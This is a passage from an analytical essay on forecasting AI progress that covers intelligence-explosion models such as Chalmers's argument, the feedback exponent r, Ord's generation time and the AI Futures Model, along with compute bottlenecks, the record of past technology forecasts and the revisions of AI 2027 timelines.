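Quanta added that no single result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. The following month, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 geometrical conjecture, and in October the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Even Demski, the optimist in the 2025 debate, had complained that when he asked models for a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to find. Having a computer check a proof line by line rules out such errors.

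Some of the skeptics could answer that reinforcement learning did much of this, so a missing ingredient arrived. That defence is risky because a claim about what language models can never do becomes empty if every successful improvement turns them into something else. Byrnes avoids this problem by counting later training, tools and supporting software as part of the language model and predicting that the whole system will fail. But he also wrote that learning by imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, beyond which it is unclear how to make AI much better, and developers have found a way past that ceiling at least in mathematics.

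His main test remains unmet, since no AI has built a billion-dollar company alone. Eight days of unsupervised work on an operating system is far from that, but much closer than anything models could do when he wrote the essay. Continual learning also remains a weakness, as Epoch AI's board-game test showed in July.

The claim about new ideas has become narrower. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) grants that AI is creative in some ways but finds that it has not yet developed conceptually new theories or structures. The paper predicts that this will change, probably sooner rather than later. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Collas goes further, treating theorems and proofs as a residue of mathematics and human understanding as its real product. No machine could refute that view by proving theorems, so the view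 does not help predict what machines will be able to do.

A new theory is a fairer test than Erdős's conjecture or the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and closer to what Ord meant. People had already posed both of those questions in terms they understood, whereas Maxwell's equations led physicists to look for waves that nobody had known to ask about.

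## The case that machines will speed up their own improvement

If AI systems take over the search for new ideas, a forecaster doesn't need to know which idea is missing or who will find it. Many people who work on AI now expect AI systems to take over this search, and think the resulting feedback loop will accelerate progress even if nobody outside it makes a great discovery.

### From Good to Chalmers

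The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published the idea of self-improving machines in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected by 2000, would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

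Vernor Vinge spread the idea in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also thought nobody could prevent it, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The economist Noah Smith quotes this reasoning in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

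Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument whose premises readers can examine one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
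3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems.

Chalmers expected human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers who can plan should manage it faster. He expected AI+, meaning AI beyond human level, to follow because developers can usually improve a method that works. One exception is copying a human brain in software, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

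The step to AI++ assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and saw how it might fail, before Thorstad attacked it. If a gain of 10 percent led to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would be only about 21 percent. Chalmers replied to this objection that small differences between designers can make an enormous difference to what they design, and gave the example of Turing, who came up with the computer while an average person comes up with nothing comparable. That example is not very strong, because Turing built on the work of many other mathematicians.

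Chalmers allowed for three kinds of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles.** People may already be close to the limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** An ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, may grow enormously without improving other abilities that people care about.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** A disaster or a shortage of resources may interrupt the process, or people or machines may choose not to continue it.

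He thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to continue. In 2010 he also thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and he would have been surprised to see such AI before 2040. His argument therefore still depended on people making breakthroughs first.

### A known source of unknown discoveries

In MacIntyre's example, a Stone Age forecaster could not predict the wheel without inventing it. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research avoids this problem by predicting where discoveries will come from without predicting what they will be.

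This makes the forecast easier to test than the claim that a breakthrough might happen. If AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress did not speed up, the forecast would be wrong. The forecast also gives people something to watch, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They want the leading laboratories to measure it in a standard way, since outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from indirect signs.

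Even if language models lack an essential ingredient, they may become good enough at research to find it. Byrnes doubts that they will help much, so he thinks the date still depends mainly on people.

### The feedback model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop as a growing workforce, because AI systems do the work of more researchers as they get better and faster at research.

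Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research input. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that developers get from a given amount of computation, and cumulative research input is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that *r* is constant and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency.

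After one doubling of input, efficiency is 2^*r* times as high, and so is research effort. The next doubling of input needs twice as much research as the last. Its length compared with the last one is therefore

2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1.2, this is about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.7, it is about 1.23, so each doubling takes 23 percent longer. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

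| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Gain in efficiency after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 64-fold |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32-fold |
| *r* = 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 11-fold |

The acceleration in the top row is easy to miss at first, because the doubling time takes almost four years to halve. But each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That cannot happen in reality, because *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches the best that a given chip can do.

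Progress can still accelerate greatly for a time when *r* is below 1. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and people need 12 months to double cumulative input. If automation then increases research effort tenfold, the next doubling takes only 1.2 months. Each later doubling takes longer, and after the first eleven the time per doubling is back to about 12 months. Those eleven doublings take less than four years in total and raise efficiency about 200-fold. If every doubling had taken 12 months, efficiency would have risen only about sixfold in the same period.

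### Estimates of *r*

Most estimates of *r* come from comparing past improvements in software with the human effort behind them. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this for several kinds of program, and their central estimates ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that such figures make an explosion driven by software alone plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

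These two papers agree partly because both draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. The past data are also biased, because researchers' computers were getting faster while they improved the software, which let them run more experiments. Crediting the whole improvement to the researchers makes *r* look higher than it would be on a fixed stock of chips.

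The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more skeptical. Smith reports that they fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas also get harder to find in the top row of the table. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of input would take twice as long whatever the value of *r*. An explosion depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find.

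On Smith's blog in September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam made a similar argument about diminishing returns and added that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November weakened the claim about AI progress.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research, but the feedback model assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it.

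Economists usually write the feedback as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

where *A* is the ability or efficiency of AI, *k* is a constant and *p* determines how strongly *A* feeds back on its own growth. (Ord calls this exponent *r*. In terms of the *r* above it equals 2 − 1/*r*, so both pass 1 together.) When *p* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date.

When machines improve in separate generations, *A* can become infinite only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI designers take two years to double the speed of computers, they can then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. But if the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without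 limit, so there is no singularity however much ability each generation adds.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can push the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore thinks that even if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will probably not reach infinity in a finite time.

This is a good argument against a literal singularity but not against acceleration. Suppose each generation takes three months and the gain in ability doubles each time, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold and so on. After eight generations, or two years, ability has risen almost 70 billion-fold.

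Ord also points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because higher efficiency means more copies of an equally able researcher. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Because the models hold the researcher's ability fixed, they cannot show what a more intelligent researcher would add.

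### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers both the quality and the quantity of research. The group divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The group starts from METR's time horizon and estimates how long a task AI must be able to complete before it could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the projected date because investment may slow, AI already helps with research, and long tasks may get easier for AI once it has mastered shorter ones.

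In the second stage, AI develops what the group calls research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results). The stage ends when AI has as much taste as the best human researcher and can do AI research without people.

The third stage is the intelligence explosion, which ends when AI levels off near the limits of intelligence. One milestone on the way is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

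Research taste matters so much in this model because chips are scarce. An AI that writes code instantly can prepare experiments faster, but the experiments still have to wait for a computer. Better taste lets the company learn more from each one. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of ability faster than the last, without more chips or better coding, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. In other simulations, ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, and the acceleration fades until the company obtains more computing power.

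When Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the parameters he considered most likely, 26 percent of simulations went from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three years. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. The group says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are guesses. The percentages therefore summarize its members' beliefs, worked out consistently, and are not measurements.

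### Scarce computation and weak links

Economists such as Charles Jones describe production as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. If research needs both thinking and experiments, an unlimited supply of thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments. A common formula for this is

speed of research = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is research labour, *C* is computation for experiments, and both are 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, and the weights of one half assume that both matter equally at present. If ρ is negative, neither can replace the other completely. As *L* becomes enormous, *L*^ρ shrinks to nothing, and the speed of research approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

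| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times as fast |
| −0.5 | 4 times as fast |
| −0.2 | 32 times as fast |

If this is right, an explosion can't continue indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. Once research reaches the ceiling, progress slows as the easy ideas run out, unless companies add more computation. Progress could still accelerate temporarily, and that acceleration might be barely noticeable or historic, depending on a number that nobody has measured reliably for AI research.

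Better software may raise the number of experiments a company can run. If it halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. But researchers often need to test ideas on the largest models, and those keep growing.

Reliance on people can also slow research. Genewein and colleagues expect any cognitive tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Automating those tasks would remove the bottleneck, but experiments will always need some computation.

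### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want people to ask how trials could become faster and more efficient, instead of ignoring this delay or treating it as the end of the discussion.

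This argument is about AI's effects, not how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, although both transformed society.

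Slow institutions would be a weaker brake on AI research itself. A company doesn't need a clinical trial or a change in professional rules before it tests a new training method on its own computers. Institutions matter more when the company needs new data centres and power lines, which is another reason so much depends on whether software can improve much while running on existing chips.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In Chalmers's terms, this is a correlation obstacle, because programming skill has not yet come with research taste. If the gap persists, the progress described in the AI Futures Model would stall in its second stage. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the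 test with newer models, so they treat the result as a finding about present systems rather than a permanent limit.

Smith doubts that the effects of AI will be gradual, even if AI improves steadily. A technology often contributes little until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting, and then raises productivity rapidly for a short time. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machines. The speed of AI's effects would therefore be poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

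### How likely forecasters think it is

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback will be strong enough. In a November 2026 conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that his main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is about a "software-only singularity". By this he means a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of computation, with little new data from the real world. It might produce ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence in this and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

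Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that weaker versions of AGI would come first, now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His two views are consistent, because his earlier argument was about the order of events and he always expected them to move fast.

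Erdil's figure is the most informative for anyone who wants to rule out an acceleration, because he is the skeptic. He considers a roughly twentyfold increase in the rate of progress unlikely, but he could hardly give a mere doubling less than a 10 percent chance. That is too high to call a doubling ruled out, whether the threshold is 5 percent or 1 percent.

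## How well past forecasts of technology have done

Erdil, Kokotajlo and Christiano have put probabilities on events that may still happen, so nobody can score their forecasts yet. Many older forecasts have reached their target dates, and researchers have checked well over a thousand of them.

### Checking old forecasts

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding work of professional futurology. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and fulfilled) to 5 (absurd), and counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower as accurate.

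*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts were judged right. The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers highest, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives lowest. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than 50 percent in every other field. Albright argues that computing and communication were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

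Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, which is ambiguous, but Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, found further evidence of their confidence in a second list. They described the "less likely" innovations on that list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The upper end of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was more likely than that.

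The US Defense Department paid for a larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at naming events that eventually happened, while numerical methods were best for predicting the timing. The project had verified 310 forecasts, and a follow-up brought the number to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

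A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 succeeded if it arrived between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though the longer ones had more years of leeway.

Those last figures come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), but the paper's own results look far better. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged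 0.65.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as success. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and the drone appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as correct because the drone existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it came well before 2013, the earliest date they would accept. People seem to be fairly good at guessing which military technologies will exist in 25 years and bad at guessing when they will arrive. Even "fairly good" is generous, since Kott and Perconti's judges worked for one of the main developers of such technology.

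### What the scores leave out

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a mostly disappointing attempt to learn from studies of past forecasts. Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast, made in 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet fulfilled the forecast on time, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370.

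Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90 percent. To score the forecasts at all, Kott and Perconti had to remove even the qualifications that sources did give. Where a source had written that a technology was possible if research went well, they changed this to a plain statement that the technology would exist.

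It is also unclear how hard the predictions were. One study that Kott and Perconti cite checked 18 predictions about mental health care thirty years later and found 13 correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The predictions of ordinary educated people of the time would be a better and more demanding comparison, but nobody collected them.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to get round some of these problems. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion. But forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts, which conflicts with the earlier finding about technology. The documents also covered population and natural resources, which change slowly and so may be easier to predict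 far ahead. Muehlhauser found these results hard to learn from too, and was not convinced by the random guesses Mullins used for comparison.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has avoided many of these faults by asking experts precise questions and recording numerical probabilities, though his questions have mainly been about politics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move.

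All these studies start from a list of predictions and count how many came true, so they leave out any technology that nobody predicted. A forecaster could get a perfect score and still miss the most important invention of the century. Kott and Perconti recognise this and consider it a more serious limitation than the vague wording.

### Predictions of AI that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Both goals were achievable, but they took about four times as long as Simon predicted.

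For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in 1960 and people in 2000 both say "in about twenty years", their estimates probably aren't based on evidence about the technology.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this since. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had used to separate the two groups recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. They agreed with her. The clustering of predictions around twenty years does not depend on that column.

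Forecasts based on computing power may have done better. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and when computers would match it, and on that basis predicted human-level AI in 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, although the only one of these dates that has passed, Moravec's 2010, was wrong.

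### Tests that AI passed early

Since 2021, by contrast, many forecasts about AI have underestimated progress. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt thought their forecasts were surprisingly bold, but the actual figure was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected for 2025.

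Forecasters predicted a score of 57.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and the actual score was 67.5 percent. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them, where they predicted 70.4 percent and the result was 66.6 percent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provided a second check. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later looked up the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

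| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious. The superforecasters were more so, and their general skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI. Across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other topics, the two groups were about equally accurate.

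In the last row, the superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold less than a 5 percent chance, and it happened within three years. Anyone who ignores events below 5 percent would have ruled it out. That alone doesn't prove the estimate was bad, just as the first chain reaction didn't prove Fermi's 10 percent estimate wrong. To judge the superforecasters fairly, someone would have to collect all the events they considered this unlikely and count how many occurred.

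In 2021, Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, so it should at least double an observer's odds on his picture of AI progress relative to Christiano's. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to at least 67. That is much weaker evidence than saying Yudkowsky "won" would suggest. Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

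### The moving dates of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast in 2021 that described the next few years of AI remarkably well, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, rather than in 2025 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and the United States restricted chip exports about a year and a half earlier than he had said. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, his median estimate for the explosion had already slipped to 2028.

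In December 2025 the group moved its forecasts later. With typical settings, its old model had put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. Most of the change came from modelling AI's help with research differently, rather than from new events in the world. In particular, the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could replace programmers completely.

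Within months the forecast dates became earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that AI could replace programmers once it completed one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, 80 percent of the time. As an illustration, if the present horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new pace, so these two reasonable changes bring the date forward by about two years.

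A further revision in mid-2026 used another measure, how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that this speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially:

months to full automation = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up at which AI can replace the programmers, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2, 20 and 5, which give 21 months. He regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's speed-up, and that would give 44 months. The group also compared the world with its scenario and found it moving 70 to 90 percent as fast. It admitted some clear misses, such as a prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects.

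Then, in November, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a probability of about 4 percent. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

| Date of forecast | What AI replaces | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
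|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Researchers | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 10, 2026 | Researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The group's changes to its dates are not enough to call it unreliable, because good forecasters change their probabilities when they get news. But they should not be able to predict the direction of those changes. Someone who gives an event a 30 percent chance and expects to say 50 percent next year should say 50 percent now. Dates that moved later and then earlier fit this rule better than dates that always slip by a year.

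The size of the shifts in the forecast is more worrying. A change in the model moved the result by three to five years with little new evidence, so the true uncertainty must be at least that large. The December revision had also weakened the assumption that AI would help with research early on, and METR's findings later supported that assumption.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent, and thinks some people are overreacting. Most of the forecasters who revised their estimates were reacting to the same report, whose best evidence Anthropic had redacted, so their revisions are not independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small community whose premises remain hotly contested.

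### What experts and superforecasters expect

Larger panels still give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The superforecasters gave the earlier date even though their performance in the 2022 tournament might have suggested they would be the more cautious group.

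Both dates are conditional on the milestone being reached this century. People who think it may never be reached had to set that possibility aside, so the medians would be later without this condition. On the other hand, the panel answered in April and May, before the November report. The AI Futures forecasters now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Slightly different definitions cannot explain a gap of about twenty years.

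We therefore can't tell from the panel's medians whether AI progress will accelerate. Someone could expect the pace to double by 2028 and still believe that the last few occupations won't be automated until 2050.

### Why forecasts fail

Many forecasts fail because nobody has defined the event. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before giving it a probability of about 6 percent. Surveys have the same problem. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Most of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but respondents were told to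 consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Similarly, until mid-2026 the AI Futures forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down.

Forecasters also tend to assume that progress will continue at its recent rate. This is usually sensible, which is why forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion in the studies, but it fails whenever the rate changes. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warned that relying only on historical data puts too much emphasis on gradual innovation. The MATH forecasters knew that larger models had been improving only slowly at mathematics, but they did not foresee Minerva, a Google model that had extra training on scientific texts, worked through problems in steps and chose its most common answer from many attempts. Mowshowitz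 notes that in 2026 Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

Forecasts can go wrong when people find another way to meet a need. According to a 2002 review cited by New Space Economy, forecasters of American energy use between 1950 and 1980 often didn't anticipate how much efficiency would improve after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, so they overestimated how much fuel a growing economy would need.

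A technology may also work as predicted but attract few buyers. AT&T launched its Picturephone, a video telephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected a million to be in use by 1980. The service cost $160 a month, and customers could call only the few other people who had one. It attracted a few hundred subscribers. A forecaster in 1960 could have correctly predicted that engineers would build a working video telephone within ten years, yet been wrong by about half a century about when most offices would use one.

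Finally, forecasters often have more to gain from an interesting prediction than from a correct one. A company that says its product is nearly ready attracts investors, and a research field that promises results soon attracts grants. Predicting something twenty years ahead is especially safe, because that is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant for an error to embarrass the forecaster. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range forecasting projects had apparently never checked their own predictions.

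### Whether the errors lean one way

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. But the error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. Suppose that of 100 predicted events, 30 happened early, 30 happened late and 40 still have not happened. The measurable errors would be evenly split between early and late, yet 70 of the 100 forecasts would have been too optimistic. Past forecasts of technology were probably too optimistic overall.

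Whether AI forecasts are too optimistic or too cautious depends on the kind of question. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This fits the scores on MATH and MMLU and the Olympiad medal, but not the earlier decades, when Simon and Moravec were too optimistic. The recent surprises also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All four of the tournament's AI questions and both of Steinhardt's big misses concern language models or mathematics between 2021 and 2025, so a single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could explain nearly all of them.

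Over the same period, some forecasts of what AI would do outside tests were too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks AI could reliably complete there were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and at OpenAI the gap widened from June to October 2026. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

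Recent experience suggests moving the date earlier for forecasts of scores on tests that developers are working to improve, but the older record and Naam's data are reasons to move it later for forecasts that AI will replace a whole profession. Whether AI's rate of improvement will double is a question of the first kind if improvement is measured by an index of test scores, and superforecasters' probabilities on such questions have been too low.

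## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The history of technologies can show how often inventions that nobody predicted upset a trend, which scoring old predictions cannot. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### How AI Impacts searched

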